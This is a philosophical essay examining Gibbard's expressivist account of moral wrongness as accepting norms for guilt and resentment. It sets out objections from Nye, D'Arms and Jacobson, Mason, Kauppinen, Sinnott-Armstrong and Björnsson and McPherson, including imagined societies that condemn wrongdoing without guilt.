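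In other cases an unwarranted feeling persists and the person disowns it. The man whose car broke down may go on feeling guilty but try not to act on it. According to Nye, if someone feels guilty about knocking over a lamp, but the guilt does not seem to her warranted in any way, the feeling alone is no evidence that she ought to feel guilty. A lingering suspicion that she really is to blame would be some evidence. Disowning a feeling is a weak form of governance, but it does affect what the person later thinks and does.

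A thought can also produce a feeling without governing it in Gibbard's sense. Nye imagines that Bill has taken Scott's lunch money. Scott knows that anger would be justified, but he only feels hurt and powerless. Then he asks himself what kind of wimp he is being, and immediately becomes angry. His pride has made him angry, but the cowardice of not being angry is no part of what makes Bill blameworthy. Nye doubts that we can define the right kind of influence by its effects alone, because enough neurosurgery could make any judgment produce any feeling. He thinks we should instead use typical signs, such as recalcitrance dissonance, to identify a mechanism that humans actually have, and then explain governance by that mechanism.

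The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom Gibbard discusses at the start of his lectures, gives reason to doubt that the mechanism often works. Haidt argues that people mostly reach moral conclusions by quick emotional intuition and then reason to build a case for what they already think. He allows that reasoning is sometimes effective, such as when people have enough time and no prior judgment to defend. If he is right, someone who has just lost a piece of cake is more likely to decide that the other person was greedy than to calm down. Clavien (2009), in *Gibbard's expressivism*, compares Gibbard's assumptions with empirical research and concludes that the research casts doubt on normative governance and on Gibbard's reduction of morality to anger and guilt.

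Gibbard can reply that he needs only a tendency, which other influences may often defeat. Discussion also involves other people, who have no stake in the cake and can correct a judgment that the person who made it would have defended. Still, the tendency can't be negligible. If judgments about warrant hardly ever affected feelings, it would be hard to see why accepting a norm for guilt is more than having an opinion about guilt.

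### A hypocrite, a lapsed believer and an anthropologist

Suppose the neighbour has a colleague who lectures everyone about keeping their word but breaks his own whenever it suits him. If he tells his oldest friends that promises are for fools, he would not avow the norm in unconstrained discussion, so he does not accept it. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that frankness doesn't guarantee acceptance. His students relax their self-censorship and avow extreme libertarianism or nihilism without believing it, to see whether they can defend it consistently. This is a good objection to using avowal alone as the test, but Gibbard also requires governance, and the views these students avow presumably have no effect on what they do or feel outside the classroom.

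The case is harder if the colleague is sincere. He would avow the norm to anybody, but he breaks promise after promise and never feels guilty. Since Gibbard's definition requires governance as well as avowal, it seems to imply that the colleague does not accept the norm. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that such cases pose a dilemma, and his example is a gambler who thinks he must report his winnings for tax but has no motivation to do it. If acceptance requires governance, Gibbard has to deny that the gambler accepts the norm. If avowal is enough, the theory is no longer distinctively expressivist, because people who think that moral judgments describe facts also expect us to avow what we believe.

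Gibbard has a possible reply to this dilemma. Because the norms behind "wrong" are for feelings, they could still govern the gambler if he tended to feel guilty about keeping quiet. Sinnott-Armstrong insists that the gambler need not feel any particular way either. But if someone felt nothing about broken promises, his own or anyone else's, many people would doubt that he really thinks promise-breaking wrong. Real hypocrites are more often governed by part of the norm, since they resent people who break promises to them but feel no guilt about breaking their own. It seems best to say that acceptance comes in degrees and that such people accept the norm in part.

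In the opposite case, a person feels guilt without accepting a norm that requires it. A woman whose family forbade all amusement on Sundays gave up her family's religion at twenty, but she still feels guilty when she watches a film on a Sunday afternoon. If asked, she says there is nothing wrong with it, and she lets her children do as they like. She is in the grip of a norm that requires guilt, much as Milgram's volunteers were in the grip of the norm of cooperation. The norm she accepts does not call for guilt, and it has some influence on her. She finishes the film and apologises to nobody, and the guilt may fade over the years.

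An anthropologist can know a norm fully without accepting it or being in its grip. Suppose she studies a people who think it wrong to speak the name of a dead relative. She can say exactly when they expect guilt, what excuses they allow, and how they would judge a case that has never come up, perhaps better than most of them could. But when she says "one must not speak the name", she means only that they have this norm. If two of their rules conflict, she records the conflict and feels no need to resolve it. When an elder corrects her, she changes her notes. At home she speaks her dead father's name without guilt and thinks none is called for.

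If she stayed for twenty years, she might begin to feel a pang whenever she heard such a name. She would then be in the grip of the norm, but she would not accept it as long as she thought the pang unwarranted. Avoiding the names out of courtesy would not amount to accepting the norm either. She might accept a norm that guests should respect their hosts' customs, but that is a different norm and leads to different feelings.

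### Nye's deep acceptance

Nye thinks that Gibbard's theory suits conversation better than solitary thought. Suppose the neighbour lies awake wondering whether she has been too hard on the man. Gibbard wrote little about such thinking in 1990, and he treated it as "imaginative rehearsal" for discussion with others. Nye asks how a rehearsal could settle the question. It would be far-fetched to suppose that her mind splits into parts that accept different systems of norms and then influence one another. If she only imagines arguing with the brother, she seems to be planning how to convince him rather than trying to find out whether she is right. She may also have no rival view in mind.

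Nye also objects that people who reflect in this way seem to be trying to discover something. Many of us feel that we owe a great deal to a person suffering in front of us and little to one far away, but we also feel that distance in itself cannot matter. We might resolve the conflict by arguing that distance only seems important because we are usually less able to help people who are far away. This argument discredits the intuition that distance matters by explaining it without supposing that it is true. According to Nye, the method presupposes that some of our other intuitions do depend on the truth, and an expressivist cannot say this because on his view there are no normative facts to explain them.

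He himself proposes two ways to accept a norm. To accept one in the shallow sense is to have a distinctive tendency to conform to it, together with recalcitrance dissonance when the tendency fails. But mistakes in reasoning suggest that there is also a deeper sense. Someone might believe that if society should be communist, it should redistribute income, and also that it should not be communist. He might then invalidly conclude that it should not redistribute income. It would be odd to say that he accepts a rule of logic that permits such inferences. More probably, he accepts the same rules as everybody else and is mistaken about what they permit.

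Deep acceptance therefore has three components: an underlying state of accepting the norm, a representation of what the norm prescribes, and the resulting belief or feeling. The representation guides the person even when it is inaccurate. For example, the neighbour might deeply accept a norm on which guilt is apt only for breaking promises that somebody relied on, but think it covers every promise. She would then tend to feel guilty about breaking a promise that everyone had forgotten. On Nye's account, when she lies awake, she is trying to find out what her deepest norms really prescribe.

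Nye needs to explain why the wider reading is a mistake rather than part of the norm. He adapts an idea from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A cow on a dark night can make someone think "horse", but only because horses make him think it, and the reverse is not true. Similarly, the norm gives the impression that forgotten promises count, but only because it gives the impression that relied-on promises count and the two kinds of promise look alike. Nye admits that it is something of a mystery how one thing can depend on another in this way.

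He combines deep acceptance with a non-expressivist theory. Under this theory, judging that a feeling is fitting for someone means judging that the most fundamental norms that person deeply accepts prescribe it. The neighbour's judgment about the man's guilt would therefore be a belief about the man's psychology.

Gibbard could answer the first objection using his own theory. The wakeful neighbour has ruled out some combinations of norms and facts and is trying to narrow down the rest. She learned to do this with other people, but she can now demand consistency of herself without imagining anyone else present. She can also deal with discredited intuitions by accepting norms about which of her responses to trust, such as a norm to distrust those she has when angry or partial. Nye foresees this reply and objects that people more often consult further intuitions than investigate where their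 intuitions came from. That is probably true, but people could also accept a norm to prefer views that fit the rest of what they think.

Nye's theory faces a problem that Gibbard's does not. If the promise-breaker's most fundamental norms are entirely selfish and never prescribe guilt, Nye has to say that guilt is not fitting for him. On Gibbard's account, the neighbour can condemn both his conduct and his norms. Nye could reply that hardly anyone's deepest norms are like that, but the neighbour's condemnation does not seem to depend on finding out whether his are.

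An expressivist could still borrow the idea of deep acceptance, since he has no reason to deny that people can misunderstand their own norms. The idea does not weaken the connection between accepting a norm and feeling. For Nye, a state is the acceptance of a norm for feeling obligated only if it tends to produce representations that tend in turn to produce feelings of obligation. He thinks the state could be made of anything, so a silicon-based alien or a ghost could accept norms, but its state would have to be able to make it feel obligated.

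## What guilt and resentment are, and when they are apt

Gibbard's definition of "wrong" would be circular if feeling guilty involved thinking that one had done wrong. Kauppinen (2009) points out in "A Sentimentalist Solution to the Moral Attitude Problem" that Gibbard accepted this in 1990. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson turned the worry into a dilemma in "Expressivism, Morality, and the Emotions" (1994).

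### The circularity dilemma

Leaving excuses aside, the argument runs as follows.

1. To judge an act wrong is to judge that guilt over it is apt for the agent and resentment apt for others.
2. Guilt either contains the thought that one has done wrong, or it does not.
3. If it does, nobody can understand what it is to think guilt apt without already understanding what it is to think an act wrong. The definition is then circular.
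4. If it does not, guilt is an unpleasant state that we can describe without moral words, and someone could think this state apt without thinking that anybody had done wrong. The definition is then false.
5. So the definition is either circular or false.

To resist step 4, Gibbard has to say what makes the state guilt rather than another bad feeling, such as regret or shame. He also has to show that endorsing it amounts to a moral judgment. In *Can Expressivists Tell the Difference Between Beauty and Moral Goodness?*, Harold (2008) reports the challenge that if Gibbard defines guilt without mentioning moral attitudes, he cannot exclude cases where someone thinks an act is right but also thinks it rational to feel guilty about it.

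In an example from D'Arms and Jacobson, a couple dismiss their foreign housekeeper because his presence makes the children unhappy. It makes sense for them to feel guilty, especially because they have pandered to the children's naive bigotry. But Kauppinen observes that they might still think dismissing him was right, all things considered.

Perhaps guilt contains an evaluative thought that is not about wrongness, such as the thought that one has let down somebody who was relying on them. D'Arms and Jacobson later argued that this sort of answer makes the emotion redundant. Mason (2023), in *Morality and Blame*, uses contempt as an example. If the contemptible is whatever it is apt to feel contempt for, and contempt consists in seeing someone as ranking low by an important standard, then we could define the contemptible as what ranks low by an important standard, without mentioning contempt.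 Similarly, if guilt were only the thought that one had let somebody down, we could define wrongness as letting people down, without mentioning guilt.

Some philosophers, including John McDowell and David Wiggins, accept that their definitions are circular but deny that this is a problem. Gibbard can't easily take this position, because he wants to explain moral thinking by describing a state of mind. As McDowell objected to theories of this type, such an explanation fails if we need the moral concept to identify the state.

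### Guilt without a moral judgment in it

Nye argues in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices* that guilt need not contain a moral judgment. In his example of guilt about a broken lamp, he supposes that he took every reasonable care. If his guilt contained the judgment that he was to blame, he would hold two contradictory opinions, and we should expect signs of the conflict. He would be inclined to condemn other people for similar accidents and be in two minds about whether he deserved reproach. But he might show neither sign. D'Arms and Jacobson say much the same about people with a phobia of flying, who usually know that the drive to the airport is more dangerous, don't worry when their friends fly, and don't buy insurance when they have to fly themselves.

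A more cautious opponent might say that guilt contains something like a perception of wrongdoing, which can persist even in someone who knows he did nothing wrong, as a straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Nye replies that he could feel guilty about the lamp without even having the impression that he deserves reproach.

The opponent could still insist that the feeling about the lamp is regret. To rule this out, Nye needs an independent way to tell guilt from regret, and the example does not provide one. His better argument is a challenge, taken from Gibbard, to say what judgment guilt is supposed to contain. People have thought it wrong to harm or neglect others, but also to clone animals, swear, take drugs and omit religious observances, sometimes without thinking that anyone suffers as a result. Nye can find nothing common to all these judgments except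 that the people who make them think guilt and anger are fitting.

Nye thinks that if we treat wrongness as too basic to explain, we miss what moral judgments share with judgments about which beliefs and desires are warranted. In each case, people can coherently hold very different views about what warrants the attitude, they argue about it in much the same way, and their conclusions directly influence the attitude. Explaining wrongness in terms of guilt has the advantage of capturing these similarities, but it depends on our being able to identify guilt.

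Nye offers some help with this by describing the guilt-tinged feeling of obligation. Following Brandt, he says we have it when we see someone in trouble and feel that we "just can't" leave her. This feeling differs from fear of feeling guilty later. Suppose you had a pill that would prevent all guilt about leaving. If you only dreaded the guilt, you would have a reason to take it, but the feeling of obligation gives you no motive to take it and moves you to stay and help. Like guilt, the feeling can occur without the matching judgment. A woman may feel obligated to stay with an abusive partner even though she is thoroughly convinced that she is free to leave.

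### Guilt as an answer to anger

Gibbard himself identifies guilt biologically. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, he treats emotions as adaptive syndromes, which are patterns that evolved because they helped our ancestors. We can recognise them by their typical causes, expressions and tendencies to act. Injuries and slights typically cause anger, which shows in the face and voice and tends towards retaliation. Guilt is the counterpart of anger, and typically arises when other people are angry about what we have done, or would be if they knew. A guilty person looks contrite and tends to apologise and make amends, and this tends to appease those who are angry.

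Guilt and resentment might have evolved because they help animals cooperate. Animals that cooperate need some way to discourage cheats. Blackburn mentions that if a coyote bows to another as an invitation to play and then attacks while its partner is off guard, the pack shuns it and in effect expels it. But creatures who need one another would be worse off if every offence led to permanent exclusion, and contrition allows the quarrel to end. Mason suggests that Gibbard thinks of making amends as repairing relationships in which people avoid strife and can cooperate to mutual advantage.

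This description does not use the word "wrong". Someone with no moral opinions could study human beings, find the state that responds to anger and appeases it, and name it. That state may be hard to describe precisely, since people also appease anger out of fear. An employee may grovel to a furious manager though he thinks he has nothing to apologise for. The syndrome as a whole distinguishes guilt from fear better than any single behaviour does. The employee's fear would usually subside once he was sure that the manager could do nothing to him, whereas a guilty person often wants to make up for an act that nobody will ever discover.

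Gibbard also needs guilt to be a state that can be apt. A theory named after William James and Carl Lange identifies emotions with feelings of bodily changes, so that fear is the feeling of a racing heart and tense muscles. This would avoid the circle, but, as Mason says, an itch or the pain of a stubbed toe is neither apt nor inapt, and the same would be true of guilt if it were only a bodily feeling. We can ask whether people have reason to want what they want, and guilt as Gibbard describes it includes motives, so we can also ask whether it is warranted.

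D'Arms and Jacobson now accept something similar. They count guilt, anger, fear and shame among the "natural emotions", which are syndromes of feeling, attention and motivation that are found in all cultures and require no moral concept. But resentment, in their view, is anger sharpened by a moral thought, just as homesickness is sadness combined with the thought that one is away from home. If so, the risk of circularity now comes from resentment. Gibbard could avoid it by replacing "resentment" in his definition with plain anger, felt from the standpoint of impartial engagement.

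Harold reports another objection, from the philosopher Shaun Nichols, that children judge acts to be morally wrong long before they acquire the concept of guilt, so their judgments can hardly be about whether guilt is apt. The biological account partly answers this, because a child can have an emotion before she has a concept of it. She may also be able to think that it is all right to be cross with a boy who pushed her, which is half of Gibbard's formula. But if she has no way of thinking about guilt, Gibbard probably has to say that her judgment is a simpler forerunner of the adult one.

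### Making amends and making demands

Mason identifies guilt chiefly by its aim of making amends. Resentment aims to get the offender to feel guilty about what he did to you and to make amends. Indignation has the same aim on behalf of someone else, or of something like the natural world. The promise-breaker's guilt would move him to apologise to his friend and perhaps drive him to the next appointment, and the neighbour's indignation would move her to get him to do so.

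Defining amends as making up for a wrong would create another circular definition, so Mason describes amends by the damage they repair. Breaking the promise suggested that such promises don't matter, or that the friend doesn't. It also reduced the friend's trust and may have cost him a taxi fare. An apology can withdraw the insulting message, behaving well again can rebuild trust, and money can cover the fare. We can understand all this without knowing what "morally wrong" means.

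Mason adds that guilt and resentment are often apt when nobody has done anything morally wrong, as when one friend makes no effort to keep in touch with another. This is good evidence that the emotions don't contain the thought of moral wrongness. But it also creates a difficulty for Gibbard's formula, which implies that the neglect is wrong if the neglected friend's resentment and the other's guilt are both apt. Mason treats indignation as the central emotion of moral blame, and Gibbard would similarly have to rely on the anger of people who are not involved. An impartial observer might well think that the two friends should sort it out themselves.

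On Mason's account, indignation probably contains the evaluative thought that the offender's conduct belittled certain standards or people. This revives the charge of redundancy. Mason replies that an emotion is apt only if both its way of representing things and its motivation are apt. If Tony sees a mild danger as mild but can attend to nothing else and is desperate to escape, his fear represents the danger accurately but is still out of proportion. So someone who calls guilt apt endorses an urgent motive to make amends as well as a view of what happened.

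Mason thinks that if we dropped the emotions and said only that an act is wrong when it sends an insulting message and calls for amends, we would leave out how amends work. An apology reassures the friend largely because it expresses painful guilt, which shows that the man cares about what he did. If he sent a taxi fare and a printed card without any feeling, the friend would have the money but little reason to trust him again. The argument is persuasive for close relationships, but less so for dealings between strangers, where a reliable change in behaviour may matter more than the feeling behind it.

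According to Darwall, when we blame someone, we implicitly demand that he hold himself accountable for violating a legitimate demand, and we presuppose that we have the authority to demand this. When the neighbour blames the man, she expects him to answer to her and to recognise that she is entitled to an answer. Guilt is this kind of blame directed at oneself.

But "legitimate demand" and "authority" are not obviously easier to understand than "wrong". Mason thinks it may be best to read Darwall as saying that wrongness, blameworthiness and accountability are a connected set of concepts, each of which helps to explain the others, with none more basic than the rest. This can teach us a lot about how the concepts are related, but someone who had none of them could not use it to learn what wrongness is. Such a person could learn something new from Gibbard's biological description or Mason's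 account of amends, so these keep the definition informative. Nye's arguments remove obstacles to an informative definition, but they still need to be combined with a positive account of guilt, such as one of these. Gibbard might also adopt Darwall's description and then explain a "legitimate demand" as one that certain norms permit us to make, in which case the connected set would itself be explained in terms of accepting norms.

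### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose someone offers the man a million pounds to feel guilty about eating breakfast. He has an excellent reason to want the guilt, and perhaps to take a drug that would cause it, but he has not learned that eating breakfast was wrong. Philosophers call the money a reason of the wrong kind, because it makes the feeling worth having without making it apt.

Bad consequences, likewise, don't make a feeling inapt. In one of Mason's examples, it may be morally bad for a recently widowed parent to feel all the grief that her loss merits, because this could harm her children, but the loss still merits it. Similarly, somebody may have a reason to forgo blame because it is inconsistent with unconditional love, or may lack the standing to express it because he is a hypocrite, as Darwall says, but neither fact shows that the culprit was innocent.

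Kauppinen uses the distinction against Gibbard. He asks us to imagine Bill Clinton after the Lewinsky scandal, privately convinced that his affair was a harmless fling. Clinton might still consider guilt appropriate, perhaps because it would let him express sincere contrition and mend things with his family. He would then accept a norm prescribing guilt without thinking that he had done wrong. Gibbard can answer that Clinton thinks the guilt useful, not apt. According to Darwall, Gibbard tends to deny that such benefits are reasons for an attitude, as opposed to reasons to want to have it. Similarly, a prize for believing that the earth is flat would be a reason to want the belief, but no evidence that it is true.

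This answer works as long as Gibbard can explain the difference between apt and useful without relying on "wrong". He leaves warrant undefined, so a critic may feel that he has only named the problem. Blackburn tries to say more. He thinks the right reasons are features we can point out to others when we are trying to reach a verdict together, without appealing to anyone's private interests. For example, we might call a woman an admirable mother because she is cheerful with her children, which any unprejudiced person could appreciate. We learn nothing about her from a tyrant's offer to reward people for admiring her, and the offer will probably produce only lip service.

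According to Harold, Blackburn has also argued that guilt cannot distinguish moral judgments from others, since someone might object to guilt itself on moral grounds, thinking, for instance, that it makes people miserable and does nobody any good. But objections based on the effects of guilt are again reasons of the wrong kind. Someone who wishes that nobody ever felt guilty could consistently think that guilt fits what the promise-breaker did.

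The housekeeper case is harder because the couple's guilt seems to fit what they did, not merely to do them good. Gibbard could reply that they did something wrong by giving in to bigotry, and that guilt is apt for this even if dismissing the man was the best choice left. He could add that an impartial person who agreed that the dismissal was right would have little to be angry about except the couple's giving in. If so, guilt and impartial anger are both apt for giving in, and the case does not refute the definition. If guilt were also apt for the dismissal alone, impartial anger would not be, and Gibbard's original formula requires both. The dismissal would then not be wrong by his definition, but this leaves the uncomfortable possibility that guilt can be apt without wrongdoing.

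Kauppinen thinks we should identify moral attitudes by how they arise. Suppose Paul carried John's furniture up the stairs when John moved house, and John now refuses to help Paul because he would rather watch his new television. We typically come to disapprove of John by imagining ourselves in the position of the people involved and sharing the anger that any informed and unbiased person would feel there. We may disapprove even if Paul is good-natured and doesn't mind. Kauppinen counts an attitude as moral only if it characteristically results from this process. His proposal explains why moral judgments claim to be impartial. He admits, though, that people often judge in the heat of the moment or without any emotion, and he has to treat those judgments as dependent on the ones that arise in the usual way.

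Aptness is also a matter of degree. A brutal assault on a stranger merits far more than slight guilt in the attacker. How much anger is apt may depend on who feels it. Mason considers whether the parent of an injured child may aptly be much angrier than a stranger, even though the act is equally wrong whoever judges it. Gibbard similarly observes that the theft of a camel may warrant more anger in its owner than in people far away. If an act's wrongness depended on how much anger was apt for each person, the theft would be a serious wrong for the owner and a trivial one for everybody else. This is another reason to assess the anger from a standpoint of impartial engagement, which is the same for everyone.

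### Felt guilt and functional guilt

"Guilt" can mean a conscious, painful experience (felt guilt) or a state with guilt's typical causes and effects, whether or not anyone experiences anything (functional guilt). In humans the two usually occur together. Mason describes emotional motives as taking precedence. They prepare the body for action, direct attention towards their goal and interrupt whatever else the person is doing. Guilt typically keeps a person's mind on what he did and how he could make up for it, so the man might be unable to follow the next match.

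Mason also doubts that much of the experience of an emotion is left over, apart from bodily sensations, once we have counted how the emotion represents its object, where it directs attention and what it moves a person to do. Even the pain of guilt may come partly from wanting to make amends and not having done so. This makes it less surprising that felt and functional guilt go together in us, but it does not prove that every being with the functional state would feel something.

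A person can also "feel guilty" in a standing sense. For years, Beth may feel guilty about having hurt Sue, even while asleep, because she is disposed to feel pangs when she thinks of Sue. So someone who makes a moral judgment but feels neither guilt nor resentment must lack these dispositions as well as present pangs.

What else such a judge lacks depends on what guilt is. A woman who has broken an important promise might think of little else until she has apologised and put things right, even though nobody would have found out, yet truthfully report that none of it was painful. If guilt were the judgment that one has done wrong, she would have it, and a judge with no guilt could never condemn their own conduct. She would have no guilt if it were a bodily sensation, and a judge without a body could have none either.

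On Gibbard's biological account, she has most or all of the syndrome, depending on whether the pain is an essential part of it. A judge who had neither emotion in this sense would not be disposed to respond to other people's anger with contrition, or to injuries with anger. Nye would look for the sense that she "just can't" do certain things, which he describes as a feeling. Mason would mainly ask whether she has an urgent motive to make amends. A person who felt the pang but had no such motive, even though he could easily repair the damage, would have a defective form of guilt that did not fit what he had done. On Darwall's account, a judge with neither guilt nor resentment would not hold herself or anyone else accountable, even if she could accurately describe the demands other people make.

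## Communities that condemn without guilt and resentment

Gibbard's definition might fit people like the neighbour and still be too narrow. There could be people who keep their promises, argue about which ones they may break, and condemn anyone who breaks the rest, but who feel emotions other than guilt and resentment when they condemn, or hardly any emotion. If such people can think an act wrong, then thinking an act wrong is not the same as accepting norms for guilt and resentment.

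### Merli's dilemma

Merli (2008), in *Expressivism and the Limits of Moral Disagreement*, argues that expressivists must specify which states of mind moral judgments express, and that they face problems whether or not they do. If their description is too loose, it doesn't distinguish moral judgments from other kinds of assessment. Björnsson and McPherson describe a sports fan who boos her own team for playing badly. Her boo expresses a negative attitude, but she need not disagree with someone who thinks the players are morally beyond reproach, so a moral judgment must be more than a negative attitude.

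If expressivists narrow the description to exclude the fan, they also exclude people who seem to be making moral judgments. Merli thinks we can always construct what looks like a real moral dispute in which somebody lacks the attitude the theory requires. He thinks this is possible because our intuitions about who has moral concepts do not follow differences in people's non-cognitive states.

Gibbard's description of moral judgment is narrow. A fan who boos a goalkeeper who tried his best presumably doesn't think the goalkeeper ought to feel guilty, so Gibbard can explain why booing is not moral condemnation. But his description may also exclude some judgments that are moral.

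Expressivists can't easily dismiss this sort of argument, because they invented it. In 1952 the British philosopher R. M. Hare imagined missionaries meeting cannibals who use a word to commend things, much as we use "good", but apply it to violent and cruel acts. Hare thought the missionaries should translate the word as "good" and conclude that they and the cannibals disagree about what is good. If so, the word's meaning does not depend on which acts people apply it to. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons later invented subtler cases, set on a "moral twin earth". Moral words there guide conduct as ours do, but there is a slight difference in the facts that, according to a rival theory, fix their meaning. Merli instead keeps the use of the words the same and varies the attitude.

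His cases involve whole communities because an expressivist can often explain away a single exception. A cynic who calls things wrong without feeling anything may have feelings that his cynicism masks, or he may intend to talk about whatever the people around him are talking about. If everyone in a community has unusual emotions, there are no ordinary judges to rely on.

### Two imagined societies

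Björnsson and McPherson describe an alien society much like our own. Its members use "wrong" to criticise one another, to decide what to do and to coordinate. They apply the word to very similar acts and have similar disputes about it. If a man there promised to drive his friend to hospital but stayed at home to watch a match, his neighbour would call it wrong, and his brother might disagree. But the neighbour would mean to hold him in contempt, and would think he ought to be ashamed. The aliens may sometimes feel guilt and resentment too, but the link between these feelings and "wrong" is too weak to be part of what the word means.

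The aliens' emotions are close to guilt and resentment. *The Moral Emotions* (Haidt, 2003) groups contempt with anger, and shame with guilt. We would naturally translate the aliens' "wrong" as our own, and think that we could argue with them about promises.

Gibbard might respond by loosening his definition, so that judging an act wrong means planning some kind of sanction for it. The sanction could be resentment among us, contempt on the alien planet, and a calculated threat somewhere else. Björnsson and McPherson therefore describe another society, whose judgments of wrongness have no essential connection with sanctions. Its members plan to prevent the acts they call wrong.

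A woman in this society who thinks it would be wrong to break her promise typically decides to keep it. If she hears that the man intends to stay at home, she tries to stop him. She might threaten him, but her people usually think it is better to make him aware of what he is about to do, or to ask him to consider how it will affect what others expect of him and whether they will keep cooperating with him. If they stopped relying on him, this would be a sanction only if they did it to punish him or teach him a lesson. Björnsson and McPherson think that these people could share our concept of wrongness and just have different ideas about how to deal with wrongdoers.

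Neither society has to be realistic. If Gibbard's definition is meant to give the meaning of "wrong", one possible society of this kind is enough to refute it. He could still hold that human judgments of wrongness always involve norms for guilt and resentment, but that would be a claim about human psychology.

### The argument from disagreement

Mason sets out the argument in steps, as an objection to his own analysis, which resembles Gibbard's. Applied to Gibbard, the argument goes roughly like this.

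1. When the neighbour says that an act is wrong and a member of one of these societies says that it is not, they disagree in substance.
2. They disagree in substance only if they both use "wrong" to express the same concept.
3. So they both use "wrong" to express the same concept.
4. Gibbard's analysis is not correct for the concept that the other society expresses, because its members do not connect "wrong" with guilt and resentment in the way he requires.
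5. So Gibbard's analysis is not correct for the neighbour's concept either.

Disagreement in substance differs from a merely verbal dispute. If one person says that the bank is on the left, meaning the river bank, and another says that it is on the right, meaning the place where she keeps her money, their dispute is merely verbal. Steps 3 and 5 follow from the other steps, so Gibbard has to reject 1, 2 or 4.

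The first premise requires that we can imagine a word that criticizes people in the same way as "wrong" but goes with different emotions. Mason doubts that we can. When we say that someone acted wrongly, we imply that he usually has a reason to make amends, which is what guilt and resentment aim at. Shame makes people want to hide in the short term, though in the longer term it may lead them to improve themselves. They may also be ashamed of being short or having no wit, as well as of being dishonest. Contempt makes people withdraw. So in a society that relied on shame and contempt, the man would probably avoid his friend and perhaps resolve to become more dependable, while the friend would have less to do with him. Their word would therefore mean something like our "disgraceful".

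This makes the case harder to imagine, but perhaps not impossible. A man who was ashamed of being unreliable might think he could live it down only by apologising and driving his friend to the next appointment. Mason allows that making amends may be part of a project of self-improvement, though he thinks amends are much less closely connected with shame than with guilt. Custom could make up for this weaker connection if the aliens all expected a promise-breaker to compensate his friend, whatever he felt.

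Mason's reply is weaker against the society that relies on prevention, which he does not discuss. Its members have a practical reason to make amends, since a friendship without trust makes cooperation difficult and further broken promises more likely. Mason would say that an apology made without guilt does little to restore trust. The members might answer that a person's record of turning up reassures them more than guilt does.

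Mason also rejects the second premise, because people can disagree about what to do without sharing a concept of wrongness. Suppose someone from a culture that prizes honour calls fighting a duel honourable, and the neighbour calls it wrong. "Honourable" and "wrong" express different concepts, but the two still disagree about whether to fight. The neighbour and the aliens typically decide what to do based on what they conclude is "wrong", so she could disagree with them in the same way.

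But this seems to explain only some of the disagreement. Suppose the neighbour and an alien both think the man should not stay up until three watching matches before a day's work. She thinks it would merely be foolish, but the alien insists that it would be wrong, so they still disagree about something. Gibbard could say that they disagree about how to feel, since the alien thinks contempt is called for and she does not. This would work here, but not if she thought that contempt is never called for, because it amounts to giving up on a person. She and the alien would then disagree about contempt even when they both condemned the broken promise. But it would be natural to say that they agreed that the man had acted wrongly and disagreed about how to treat him.

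Gibbard might question the fourth premise by denying that the aliens lack guilt. Whether he can depends on what guilt is. He describes it biologically, but according to Sinnott-Armstrong, anthropological evidence led him to conclude in 1990 that biological function could not explain what guilt and anger are. He settled on an account that refers to how people think of their own states. Someone who thinks of himself as guilty sees himself as being in a state that certain acts of his own typically cause, that shows in a guilty manner, and that typically moves him to apologise and make amends. An observer can identify those acts by looking at the central cases in which the person's culture considers people to be at fault.

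On this account, whether people have guilt depends partly on their culture. A people could share our biological capacities but have no conception of guilt, and then it is hard to see how they could accept norms for it. Gibbard would have to say that they make no moral judgments in the narrow sense, though they could still have norms for how to act and for when their own emotions make sense. He says something similar about young children, whose concepts he calls "near-moral". That term suits a child who has not yet learned to ask whether her anger is warranted, but it seems wrong for adults who have argued about promises all their lives.

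The account also suggests a better reply. If what we called the aliens' shame typically follows acts they regard as faults, and moves them to apologise and make amends, then it is hard to say why it isn't guilt. If it only makes them hide, we have Mason's reason to doubt that their word means "wrong". So the more closely the aliens' practice resembles ours, the less clear it is that they lack guilt. This reply is less effective against the society that relies on prevention, whose members may have no typical feeling after a fault.

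Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that Gibbard can pick out guilt in this way. Moral vegetarians often say they feel guilty after eating meat, although their culture does not regard eating meat as a central case of fault. They don't typically look guilty, and they have nobody to apologise to. Where Sinnott-Armstrong grew up, putting the fork on the right of the plate was a standard example of a mistake, but the embarrassment it caused doesn't show what guilt is. To exclude this example, an observer must already know that the placement of forks is a matter of etiquette and not of morality. An anthropologist looking for guilt among strangers would likewise need to know which of their faults were moral ones.

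Finally, Gibbard could accept that his analysis excludes some possible judges and deny that this defeats it. He wrote in 1990 that an analysis may be a proposal to give a troublesome term a clearer sense. In his view, any analysis strains its concept, and when it keeps us from saying things we want to say, we have to consider how important it is to go on saying them. Mason rejects a similar defence of his own analysis because he wants it to fit our actual concept fairly closely as well as improve it. We would lose little by denying that distant aliens think anything wrong, but we would lose much more by denying that people think anything wrong if we had to live with them and wanted to change their minds.

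### Three other ways to identify a moral attitude

According to Björnsson and McPherson, Blackburn suggested in a 1991 reply that we attribute moral views to people with unusual attitudes because we have a practical need to engage with them in conversation, whether to change their attitudes or to campaign against them. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn adds that people may express an ethic through disdain instead of anger, or through "colourless administrative controls on conduct". He thinks the moral attitude is hard to define because human emotions and motives take so many forms.

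But not all disdain is moral, so Blackburn needs a way to tell which attitudes count. Kauppinen reports that Blackburn uses a scale of "emotional ascent". It starts with simple preferences and rises to preferences that we would like other people to share. Ethics begins roughly at the next stage, where we demand that others share our preferences and are against anyone who doesn't.

The philosopher Alexander Miller objects that Blackburn's account still counts too many attitudes as moral. Someone who thinks murder is wrong would not be satisfied if everybody else merely found it ugly, because she wants them to disapprove of it morally. But if Blackburn says that a moral attitude is one that we demand others share *as a moral attitude*, he has used the idea he was trying to explain.

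On Blackburn's view, both of the imagined societies can make moral judgments. A being with no emotions might also be able to, if it had preferences, pressed them on others and opposed those who resisted. A being that did not care what anybody did would have no preferences to press.

Kauppinen thinks emotional ascent isn't enough for moral judgment, and imagines a man called Bob to show why. Bob is outraged at anyone who beats him at bingo or outbids him at an auction. He calls these people vicious and depraved, expects everyone else to share his outrage, and disapproves of winners who feel no guilt. He never considers anyone else's point of view. According to Kauppinen, Bob is at best imitating moral judgment.

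Kauppinen thinks Bob's attitude has the wrong origin because it does not come from impartial sympathy, in which we simulate the anger that an unbiased person would feel in the victim's position. The simulated emotion doesn't have to be anger. Kauppinen wants to include people who condemn acts out of disgust, and thinks he could extend the account to contempt. The aliens who feel shame and contempt would then count as making moral judgments, if their contempt came from impartial sympathy and not just from personal annoyance.

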